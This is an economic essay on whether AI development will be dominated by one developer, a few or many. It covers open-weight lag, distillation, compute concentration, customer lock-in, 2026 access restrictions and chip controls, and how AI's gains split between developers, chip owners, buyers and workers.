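Followers can learn from published research and from the leading companies' former employees and models. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic used it to overtake Google. But since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, leading developers have published much less about their methods. Korinek and Vipra add that new companies often have to pay extra to hire people away from the leaders.

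Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A follower sends a leading model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The leader may have spent heavily to find out which kinds of reasoning work, while the follower pays only for the answers and its own training. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. Estimates of followers' training efficiency are probably too high, because they don't count the computing power that went into the model being copied. Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking, since the follower learns mainly what the leader's model can already do.

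If leaders stopped publishing, followers would probably slow down but not stop. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 revealed almost nothing about the model's design, hardware or training data. Yet by November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. Open-weight developers, who publish their trained models so that others can run and adapt them, also learn from one another. DeepSeek, for example, published a detailed paper on how it trained V3.

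If leading developers stopped selling access to their best models, rivals would probably take longer to catch up, but nobody has seen how much longer. OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret but sold access to the model, so rivals could study its answers. Without such access, rivals could not train their own models on a leader's answers (distillation) and would be slower to learn which new abilities were possible. They could still buy chips, hire researchers and find more efficient methods.

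Leading developers also need some protection from followers. If a rival could copy each new model in a week and sell it at cost, investors would have little reason to fund the next one. The leader would spend less, and followers would soon have less to copy. Very fast copying would therefore tend to slow progress at the frontier, unless governments or companies with other income funded the research.

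### Changes of leader since 2023

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Anthropic briefly took first place on the main public leaderboard in March 2024, and Google DeepMind displaced OpenAI in August. By November OpenAI was narrowly back on top. People comparing two answers to the same request could be expected to prefer its best model to Google's about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

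Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The differences were much smaller than the margins of error, so the leading companies are better described as level. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but not first in software engineering. None of these rankings includes unreleased models.

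The most famous case of a follower catching up came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, only the previous September. Investors concluded that AI might need fewer expensive chips, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. R1 showed that a new kind of model could spread within months, but open models did not steadily close the gap with closed ones afterward. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models had come closest to the best closed ones at about the time of R1's release.

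### The gap at the end of 2026

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a useful measure of how closely other developers follow the leaders, because anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on the same scale. For each open-weight release, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

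| Open-weight model | Released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

These releases show no clear trend in the gap. After each release, the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3.

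Epoch AI's average for 2026 is a little longer, at four months, and an earlier estimate of its was three months. Both may understate how far open models lag. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the gap was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

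### Months, points and money

Measuring a model's lag in time can give a different picture from measuring it in benchmark points, because the leading models do not improve at a constant rate. On December 3, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index Raschka chose, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323. Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi in days (177 against 93), but less than one and a half times as far behind in points (45 against 31).

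Neither number measures what the gap is worth to a customer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the limit for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open model can. If the closed model's limit is 12 hours, the open model's is about seven. A customer with one-hour tasks has little reason to pay more for the closed model, but a customer with ten-hour tasks may have a very good reason to.

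The economic gap can also shrink while the benchmark gap grows. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives DeepSeek V3 a composite score of 94.1 on the benchmarks of its time, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But SemiAnalysis thinks R1, released a month after V3, could do little economically valuable work, while more recent open models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do a lot. A developer four months behind takes more business from the leader when the leader's models were already useful four months ago.

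Interconnects describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Once an open model can do one of those tasks, the price of that task falls sharply. The value of a four-month lead therefore depends on how much customers will pay for the newest tasks.

### What happened to prices

Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92 percent, or at least 78 percent a year, while also improving them. In 2025 OpenAI charged customers $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) fed into its o3 model. In August it launched GPT-5, a better model, at $1.25. Goldstein and Salib say this eightfold drop took about eight months, but o3 went on sale only in April, so it took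 less than four.

The price of a token can fall faster than the price of a finished job, because newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer. Falling prices don't rule out market power either, since a monopolist whose costs fell sharply would usually cut its prices too, though by less than competing firms would. The gap between prices and costs would be more informative, but developers rarely publish what it costs to run each model.

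Customers still pay extra for the best model. In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60 percent as much. That suggests the leading model's developer had some power over its price but could not raise it much further without losing customers whose work the cheaper model could do.

### Was the single-winner forecast wrong?

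In August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths. He argued that pessimists had been wrong to expect the leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* makes a similar case about competition policy, arguing that several years into the boom there is still little sign of lasting market power or proven harm to competition.

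Sacks described the market accurately, and his description still fitted the models released by late 2026. It is strong evidence against the prediction that OpenAI's 2023 lead would last. It is weaker evidence against the prediction that one company would pull away only after AI could do most AI research, because AI could not yet do that in August 2025. *AI 2027*, published four months before his post, also showed several companies close together in 2025 and placed the decisive acceleration in 2027.

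Many developers can now make a good model, and several give theirs away, but most people still use a model from one of three companies. *The A.I. Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, a report by the consultancy Fideres, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for around 85 percent of use in 2025 and 91 percent in 2026.

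## How two or three developers could still dominate

An oligopoly is a market in which a few sellers supply most customers, and each seller is large enough that the others must take its actions into account. If three companies' models account for about nine-tenths of use, the market for AI models is already an oligopoly. Under Premise 5, a single developer gets most of the gains, but people without capital would be no better off if two or three developers permanently shared those gains.

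Two or three developers can keep prices above cost without any agreement between them, as long as none can quickly expand to take the others' customers. Suppose a unit of AI work costs $10 to supply, and customers buy about 2 percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. A monopolist would charge $20. If several developers sell identical AI models and each has to decide in advance how much computing power to buy, a standard economic model by Antoine Augustin Cournot gives a price of $13.33 with two developers, $12 with three and $10.53 with ten. But if there are two developers and each can serve everyone, each gains by undercutting the other until the price is $10.

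A developer might dominate because it has the best model, controls the computing power (compute) that everyone needs, or has customers who find it hard to leave. These advantages don't always go together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 its models looked weaker than OpenAI's and Anthropic's at writing software on their own.

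### Smith's change of mind

In December 2025, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2025) worried in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about* that AI could work and spread quickly but make its developers too little money, because it would be a low-margin commodity like air travel or solar power. Other people who feared a bust expected AI to prove useless, or to pay off too late to repay the debts taken on to build it, as American railways did before the crash of 1873. DeLong (2025) reposted the essay with a reason to expect Smith's scenario. He thought Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft would give away good-enough AI before they let a newcomer take their customers, much as Microsoft had crushed the browser company Netscape.

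By April 2026 Smith had the opposite worry. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* describes an AI business that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to dominate, while Meta and xAI seem unable to keep up. Smith had changed his mind because of coding agents. Businesses were paying so much for them that, by Epoch AI's account, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of the year. He still thought Google and the Chinese developers might catch up if progress slowed.

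Four months is a short time for such a reversal, and a few quarters of revenue aren't enough to predict what the market will look like in ten years. But revenue is more concentrated than benchmark scores would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, although the best Chinese models are only months behind.

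### Revenue that buys compute

Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are on course to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He made this forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. Renting a megawatt of AI compute costs roughly $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. Anthropic can spend the difference on training a better model, which earns still more per megawatt and lets the company outbid everyone else for more compute.

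Something like this has already happened to xAI, which had hoped to lead the field. In the spring of 2026, it agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year.

These are Dylan Patel's figures for new capacity, using the midpoint where he gives a range. The 2028 share comes from his most aggressive case.

| Year | New AI capacity worldwide | OpenAI and Anthropic's share | Their new capacity |
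|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 9 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 22.5 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 75% | 52.5 GW |

The two companies began 2026 with about 4 gigawatts between them, so they would end 2028 with 88, or about 44 percent of the roughly 200 gigawatts he expects the world to have. He gets to a majority by measuring computing power instead of electrical power. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, and the two companies would have a larger share of the newest ones. If each year's chips did twice as much per watt as the last year's, their 88 gigawatts would provide about 61 percent of the world's computing power. But if they took only 45 percent of new capacity in 2028, they would have about 42 percent of the total. The forecast therefore depends on the two companies buying well over half of the world's new capacity in that one year.

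Dylan Patel himself calls that goal very aggressive. He thinks the companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to reach it, which they could afford only if they kept releasing their best models. The whole industry would also have to invest more than $2 trillion a year, partly with borrowed money, and governments would have to let it build the data centres.

Epoch AI's data support the direction of the forecast better than its date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, which would give them about 80 percent within five years, or by about 2031. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show Anthropic's spending on compute growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold,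 while the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold.

Google is the main obstacle to a two-company market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares the computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are too uncertain to show which was ahead. Google also designs its own chips, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone its supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using in December 2025. Some of those chips go to Anthropic, a competitor that buys them for its own use.

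OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A company that rents a data centre may not control the price. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, built capacity before it had a customer, then rented it out at two or three times the usual rate. According to Dylan Patel, it stood to recover its whole investment in a year.

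More compute does not produce a proportionately better model, either. Dylan Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. That is at least 25 times as much, but Anthropic's lead is only a few months. Patel says even the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. The rest of a developer's compute goes mostly to experiments and serving customers. He expects training to take a larger share as AI does more of the research, and compute would then matter more.

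This feedback between revenue and compute seems more likely to produce two or three dominant companies than one. OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from it, and Google can pay for chips out of its other businesses. The feedback would favour a single company only if one of them also got far ahead in research.

Control over compute would matter far more if premise 1 came true, because chips would then do the work that employees do now. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the number of AI workers a leading developer could run is growing about tenfold a year. If OpenAI could run the equivalent of 10 million workers today, it could run a billion in two years, and a few years later one company might control more labour than everyone on Earth could supply. He adds that today's models can't do most whole jobs, so these are not workers in the ordinary sense.

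### Contests that reward the best model

A company in a lawsuit needs a better model than its opponent's because it has to beat the other side, whereas a shop that just wants its accounts done correctly doesn't need a better model than its neighbour's. Noah Smith's main example in Noahpinion is cybersecurity. If attackers search for weaknesses with a very strong model, defenders need one at least as strong, so neither side can settle for a cheaper, weaker one. Smith expects the same in trading, litigation, fraud prevention and advertising.

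Suppose two companies are fighting over $100 million with even odds, and a better model would add five percentage points to either side's chance of winning. Each would pay up to $5 million for it, either to gain the advantage or to cancel the other side's. If both buy it, the odds are even again, and the developer has collected up to $10 million without changing the expected result.

The developer can charge that much only while nobody else sells an equally good model. It might earn even more by selling to only one side. Dylan Patel says the trading firm Jane Street, which sponsors the podcast, has an exclusive contract with OpenAI for a very fast version of GPT-5.6.

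In cybersecurity, defenders sometimes need only a better model than attackers can get, even if it isn't the best in existence. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking. A bank with a leading closed model therefore has about half a year to find weaknesses in its systems before criminals can search for them with an equally good, freely available model. By then the bank will need a newer model to search again, so demand for the best one continues.

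Contests reward whichever developer is ahead at the time. If the lead keeps changing hands as it did in 2025 and 2026, a few companies will take turns charging high prices. For the advantage to last, the leader would have to use its income from each round to stay ahead in the next. Much of the economy is also more like the shop than the lawsuit, although businesses that compete for the same customers are in a kind of contest.

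### Customers who can't easily leave

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapur, a fellow at the think tank New America, expect developers to have trouble making money from models alone. At least three companies sell models that perform and behave alike, their costs are similar, and customers can switch easily by using software that sends requests to any developer's model. Narayanan and Kapur point to earlier industries with expensive infrastructure. In the late 1990s, telecom companies increased their networks' capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared.

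They think developers will escape by moving "up the stack", from selling access to a model to selling finished products and, eventually, digital workers. These products accumulate a customer's documents, past conversations and procedures, which are hard to move to a rival. Employees also get used to them and forget how to work without them. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, an agent meant to work more like a teammate than a tool. An agent in every team would gather information that nobody had written down, and Narayanan and Kapur describe it as an employee the company effectively could not fire.

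If switching suppliers would cost a company $600,000 in lost work and retraining, and the company plans three years ahead, its current supplier can charge $200,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the company has a reason to leave. Rivals would know how valuable such customers are, so they would offer large discounts to win new ones. These discounts would give customers some of the money back, but mostly at the start.

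Lock-in gives each developer power over its own customers without driving the others out, so it favours several winners. They might not be the companies with the best models. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that businesses already pay for, at what looks like no extra charge, and a separate developer would find that hard to match. But large buyers can weaken lock-in by insisting, before they sign, on a right to move their data. And an agent able to learn a company's procedures might also be able to teach them to its replacement, which would make switching easier than it was with older software.

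Dylan Patel is more optimistic about what developers can charge for models themselves, because compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found demand for AI output growing much faster than supply, which supports him for now. Narayanan and Kapur think the shortage will pass. The disagreement is largely about how long chip makers need to expand. Dylan Patel thinks it will take years, partly because the machines that print advanced chips need mirrors from the German firm Zeiss, which has been slow to plan for so much demand. If he is right, the leading developers could spend what they earn during the shortage on products that lock customers in before it ends.

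### Who may use the best models

In 2026, both Anthropic and the American government began deciding who could use the most capable models. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found security flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and gave it to trusted security vendors, large technology companies and the American government under the name Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with extra restrictions. The government then intervened, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes in detail.

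| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to selected partners |
| June 2 | An executive order sets up a voluntary framework and rules out mandatory licensing |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public loses access |
| June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request, offers GPT-5.6 to only a small group |
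| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on Anthropic's models |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

The June 12 order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company replied that models already on the market posed the same risks, and that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council's *The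 Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

Limiting the release of Mythos made sense for safety, because it gave software companies time to fix flaws before criminals could find them. The case for the export controls was much weaker. Security expert Katie Moussouris, quoted by CEPA, examined the research behind them and concluded that they "harm US cybersecurity", though Anthropic had asked for her opinion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were motivated less by fear of the model than by eagerness to continue a feud with Anthropic over the military use of its AI.

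A restriction may or may not harm competition, however good its safety reason is. Project Glasswing gave some of the largest technology companies early use of the best security tool. The June controls took products away from a market leader, which helped its rivals. A secret approval process is more worrying in the long run. The Center for American Progress notes that a president could hold up one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested, though it doesn't claim this has happened. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that licensing can become a barrier that protects established companies from new ones. In October, the government still had not published its framework or said which models it covered (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so a newcomer could hardly have planned for it.

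When the leaders' best models are delayed, they earn less while followers keep releasing theirs. Dylan Patel thinks this could slow the leaders' purchases of compute. But if the leaders can use the delayed models internally, they may get further ahead in research. Dwarkesh Patel worries about a six-month wait in 2030, during which a company improves its AI in private while everyone else has only the old version.

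Developers might also hold models back for commercial reasons. Dylan Patel believes the leading companies have already begun to shift compute from customers to their own research. If a megawatt of compute is worth more to Anthropic for research than a trading firm would pay for it, Anthropic has no reason to sell it.

### Chips for the followers

American chip controls also affect how closely others can follow. In January 2026 the government eased some of them when it began to consider some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In May it reminded exporters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences. Quartz (2026) describes the suspicion that subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia had bought advanced Nvidia chips without licences.

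A stricter rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Renting such chips abroad had been a way around the export controls. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

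Suppose each new Moonshot model came out 64 days behind the best closed ones, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Moonshot would be about five months behind on average if it released a model every six months, and about eight months behind if it released one every year. With yearly releases, customers would therefore have to pay the leaders' prices for the newest kinds of work for about three months longer.

The government's reason is national security, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would benefit from weaker competition. The rule would lengthen their lead without favoring any one of them. It is unlikely to eliminate open-weight competition, because other Chinese developers may have more chips and American ones such as Amazon can buy as many as they can afford.

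### An underclass without access

Some critics, including Tanya Verma and the programmer George Hotz, fear that restricted access could itself create an underclass. In *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* (2026), Hotz argues that companies use the language of safety to justify selling AI only through their own servers, and that this makes their users dependent "serfs". He wants people to own and run their models themselves.

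The people the critics have in mind could still work, but they would have to compete against others with much better tools. A freelance security researcher without Mythos is at a serious disadvantage against a firm that has it. That disadvantage would become permanent, though, only if the restrictions lasted and the alternatives stayed poor. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and GPT-5.6 was in limited release for 12 days. In August, Dylan Patel cited OpenAI's decision not to release its Astra model as an early sign of a trend, but by September GPT-6 Astra was on the market. Mythos 5 is a better example for the critics, because ordinary customers still couldn't use it after the government lifted its controls.

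Restrictions also give people a reason to look for alternatives. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the events of June led businesses and governments to look for AI that nobody else could switch off. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, large and expensive machines whose critics eventually built personal computers. But it doubts that AI will follow the same path soon, because the United States has fallen behind in open-weight models and closed ones face growing restrictions.

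Access to good models would also help people less if premise 1 came true. Someone who could use the best model but owned no chips could offer nothing that chip owners couldn't produce themselves. Verma and Hotz's fear is therefore most serious for the years before full automation, when people with the best tools can still earn more than others and buy capital with the extra income.

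## Who gains when many developers sell similar AI

Without premise 5, several developers sell AI that does the same work about equally well. Suppose an hour of some task costs an employer $40 when a person does it, and AI can do the same work at a cost of $2, which covers chips, electricity and a normal return for investors. The price developers charge determines who gets the $38 difference.

| Market | Price of AI | Developer keeps | Owners of chips and data centres keep | Buyer saves |
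|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $39 | $37 | $0 | $1 |
| Competing sellers, scarce chips | $15 | $0 | $13 | $25 |
| Competing sellers, plentiful chips | $2 | $0 | $0 | $38 |

A single seller can charge $39 because the buyer's only alternative is a person at $40. If several developers sell the same thing, each gains by undercutting the others until the price falls to about $2. But if there are too few chips to do all the work customers want at $2, customers bid the price up to, say, $15. Developers can't keep the extra $13, because they bid against one another for chips. The buyer's saving is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay.

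A single seller may charge less than $39 an hour, because a lower price would lead customers to use AI for work they wouldn't pay $39 an hour for. If they buy about 2 percent more for each 1 percent cut in price, the seller makes the most profit at $4. It then makes $2 an hour instead of $37 but sells about 95 times as many hours, so its profit is about five times as large. It could also charge $39 for some tasks and $4 for others, as airlines charge different fares for the same flight. A single seller keeps nearly all the gain only if customers would buy about the same amount at any price up to $39, or if it can charge each customer the most that customer would pay.

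### What competition does to wages

A person can't charge more for a task than the price of AI that does the same task. Competition between developers lowers that price from $39 to $2, which moves the gains from the developer to buyers. Someone who earns a living by selling the task may therefore be much worse off than under a monopoly.

Suppose a bookkeeper works 2,000 hours a year at $40 an hour and spends all $80,000 she earns. She spends 60 percent of it on things whose prices fall in step with the price of AI work, and the rest on things like rent, whose prices stay the same.

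| Price of AI | Her income | Cost of what she used to buy | Share she can now afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80,000 | $80,000 | 100% |
| $39 | $78,000 | $78,800 | 99% |
| $15 | $30,000 | $50,000 | 60% |
| $2 | $4,000 | $34,400 | 12% |

In the last row, a pensioner with a fixed income of $80,000 and the same spending habits could buy everything she used to buy and have $45,600 left. Competition benefits people whose income doesn't depend on work that AI can do. These include pensioners and shareholders, as well as nurses and plumbers for as long as machines can't replace them.

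The bookkeeper's $78,000 under a monopoly isn't secure either. The monopolist, with costs of $2 an hour, could undercut her whenever it wanted her share of the business, and if bookkeepers offered to work for $30, it would probably cut its price to $29. She doesn't have to accept $2 an hour while other jobs pay more, but if premise 1 is true, AI can do every task as cheaply.

Having many developers therefore weakens the monopoly argument but not the ownership argument. No developer earns $37 an hour, but no employer pays a person $40 an hour either. The $2 goes to the owners of chips, power stations and other capital. Buyers gain in proportion to what they spend on things AI makes cheaper, so a household that spends $1 million a year on them gains 50 times as much as one that spends $20,000.

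### Why developers may keep little

Some AI companies and their investors seem to expect the winner to collect the wages of the workers it replaces. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) puts white-collar wages at about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. He cites the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. In it, SpaceX estimates its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80 percent of it from business applications. Since the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on software and IT, Graylin infers that the rest must be wages.

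If all white-collar work were like the task in the example, a single seller charging $39 could collect about $29 trillion of the $30 trillion. Competing sellers charging $2 would collect $1.5 trillion for the same work and spend nearly all of it on running the models.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), also expect developers to keep little of the value. They say developers' customers can leave at once, while their suppliers each dominate their own market. A business can switch AI models by changing a setting, whereas people stay on Facebook because their friends are there. Cheap open-weight models also limit what the leading developers can charge. The most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million tokens of output, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

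That price gap is also evidence against Garicano and Saa-Requejo. If customers can switch in minutes and many still pay about 22 times as much for Claude, they must think it is worth much more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue more convincingly that high prices needn't lead to high profits, because a developer has to spend what it earns on ever more expensive training to stay ahead. They compare AI developers to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. By 1980 EMI needed rescuing because it had put all its revenue from the scanner into keeping its lead. They accept that a developer could do better where its models learn from use, perhaps in coding, or where AI improves itself.

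Graylin's main comparison is Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic. In March 2000 it was the world's most valuable company, at about $555 billion. Its shares then lost more than 86 percent of their value and didn't regain their peak until December 2025, although the internet grew much as investors had hoped. This is a good warning against buying AI shares at any price, but it is weaker evidence about who gains from a technology, since a company can earn large profits and still be a bad investment for people who paid too much.

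Graylin has invested in more than 100 companies and calls himself "a beneficiary of the AI boom". The low prices he predicts would hurt anyone with shares in a leading developer but help start-ups that buy AI.

### Who keeps the buyer's saving

In most cases the first buyer is an employer. An accounting firm that pays $2 instead of $40 keeps the $38 until its competitors do the same. The firms then cut their fees, and the saving passes to their clients. Graylin expects this sequence in general. He worked on a Stanford study of 51 successful AI projects at companies. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI worked alone and passed difficult cases to people, compared with 30 percent where a person had to approve its work. He notes that the companies using the AI, rather than its developers, kept these gains. The study looked only at successful projects, so a typical company probably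 gained less.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think some employers will keep their savings from AI for a long time, because reorganising work is harder than buying a model. A tax authority could use AI to find suspected fraud, but it would still have to justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a cleverer model would hardly speed that up. From 2009 the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors spend about half their day filling them in. Their argument is convincing for the next few years but much less so under full automation, when AI could do the reorganising and a new company could start without old procedures to change.

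An employer with no competitors might never pass its savings from automation on to customers. Goldstein and Salib point out that monopolies outside the AI industry could make large profits from automation even if AI developers don't.

Employers might also automate so much that they hurt their own sales. Graylin cites *The AI Layoff Trap*, in which Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this problem. For example, if one of 20 equal firms saves $38 by automating an hour of work, and workers then spend $30 less, the lost sales are split equally among all 20, so the firm that automated loses only $1.50. Every firm has a reason to automate, and each ends up losing sales because of the others' layoffs. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation would solve this.

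Some people predict that the whole economy will shrink as workers stop spending. Imas told Patel that this is unlikely. The money that employers no longer pay in wages goes to owners or customers, so total spending would fall only if they didn't want to buy or invest more. Imas is probably right about the total, but spending could still move from shops that serve former workers to companies that build data centres.

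### Goldstein and Salib's 2045

Goldstein and Salib think a competitive AI industry could even reduce wealth inequality. In their 2045 scenario, four AI companies keep only $400 billion of the $40 trillion they take in, so investors in the models earn poor returns and most of the new output goes to other people. The scenario assumes that the world economy grows by 10 percent a year, as South Korea's and China's once did, and that the four companies have automated about 6 percent of it.

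Goldstein and Salib chose this scenario partly because it is surprising, and they don't say it is the most likely one. It illustrates well how AI could transform the economy without enriching its developers. But if AI has taken over only 6 percent of the economy, people presumably still earn wages in much of the rest, so premise 1 is false. The scenario therefore can't show that competition would prevent an underclass once people's work had lost its value.

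The four companies would also spend $39.6 trillion a year, much of which could become profit for their suppliers. Goldstein and Salib accept that a company elsewhere in the supply chain might take the gains, and mention TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print them. If half the money went to suppliers as profitable as Nvidia, which now keeps about 56 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, those suppliers would earn about $11 trillion a year, or 28 times as much as the four AI companies. Whether inequality fell would then depend mostly on who owned the suppliers.

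### Electricity or social media

Imas asks whether AI will turn out more like electricity or social media. Con Edison has a monopoly on delivering electricity in New York, but people don't generally think of it as a threat to society, because most of the benefits of electricity go to the people and businesses that use it. Social media also reached almost everyone, but the platforms kept much of the gain. Imas thinks the outcome for AI depends a lot on open models, because if they stay six to nine months behind the best closed ones, everyone will have AGI within months of its invention.

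He doesn't predict which comparison will prove right. His employer, Google DeepMind, would probably earn more if AI resembled social media. New York's regulators control what Con Edison may charge, so a monopoly on AI might not be as harmless without similar regulation.

Who keeps the gains from AI would affect how easily people could invest in it. If AI is like electricity, most successful companies will use it, and anyone with an index fund will own part of the gains. If a few private companies keep the gains, index funds could miss them. Trammell told Patel that he isn't very worried about this, because most of the value of American companies is still in public ones and the big AI developers are preparing to sell shares to the public.

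However, people who own index funds share only in the gains that companies keep. If competition makes companies pass all their savings from AI on to customers, people will gain from AI mainly through lower prices.

### When cheap AI helps people without capital

Lower prices let small savings buy more. If goods fell to a twentieth of their current price, $10,000 in the bank would buy as much of them as $200,000 does now. Trammell argues that if AI is productive enough to replace many workers, either interest rates will be very high or prices will fall quickly, and in both cases a little saving will buy a lot of consumption. This is encouraging for people with modest savings, but it offers little to the quarter of Americans who have no net wealth, unless they can save something before their wages fall.

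Cheap AI also makes it easier to work for oneself. Suppose a freelance designer used to spend ten hours on a website and charge $400. AI now does nine hours of that work for $18, and she does the remaining hour. If she could still charge $400, she would earn $382 for that hour. But other designers have the same tools and will undercut her until a website costs about $58, which leaves her with the same $40 an hour as before. Each website now takes a tenth as much of a designer's time, so designers as a group will have less work unless customers buy ten times as many websites. Designers who learn to use the tools early can earn much more for a while and invest what they save.

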